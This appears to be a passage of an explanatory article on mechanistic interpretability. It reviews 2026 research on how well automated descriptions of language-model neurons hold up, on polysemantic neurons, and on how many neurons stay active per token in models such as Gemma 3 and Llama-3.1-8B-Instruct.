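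- In the simulation test, a model used the description to estimate the neuron's strong activations token by token. The researchers put these estimates in place of the real activations and recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.
- In input synthesis, a model wrote text to match the description. Some of it activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

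Suppose switching a neuron off increases the model's prediction error by 0.010, of which 0.008 is recoverable. A simulation score of 73% means that the simulated activations remove about 0.0058 of that increase.

Input synthesis resembles activation maximisation, but in the version that DeepTech describes from Cammarata's essay, the agent that writes the text sees only the description, not the neuron's weights or activations. It can't exploit quirks of the neuron as gradient-based optimisation can, so a high activation is evidence for the description. The same test would work for images. Someone who has read "a sharp V that opens outwards" but has never seen neuron 55's images could draw ten pictures, and the researcher could measure how strongly they excite the neuron.

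Detection tests are fairly easy to pass when they compare matching texts with random text. A neuron for Colorado and a neuron for the American West could both pass with the description "places in the American West". A harder test in Cammarata's essay covered 200 random neurons and included near misses, which were texts with a similar meaning that should not activate the neuron. Among the descriptions that the agents could properly assess, 76% of the matching texts activated the neuron strongly, compared with 11% of the near misses. This is good evidence that the descriptions are fairly specific, though it doesn't rule out rare second functions.

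In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's Fellows programme, studied what neurons add to a model's output. They tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but the neuron's effect on the output is the same. Sweeps over inputs would miss this shared effect, and an automated description of what activates the neuron didn't mention "John".

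In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers found practical uses for neurons. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Some researchers don't accept that language models are "clean". In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson still described neurons as polysemantic, with each one contributing to several features depending on the context (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters replied to both Goodfire pieces that such results depend on which prompts the researchers test.

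The most detailed reply concerns how many neurons a model needs. Tigges and colleagues had found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has far more neurons.

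Goodfire's figure also left out a part of the model that is always active. inneratom-ai calculates that including it raises the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule from 7.8% to about 18%. These counts mean that explaining a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even with a perfect description of each one. They don't show that any description is wrong.
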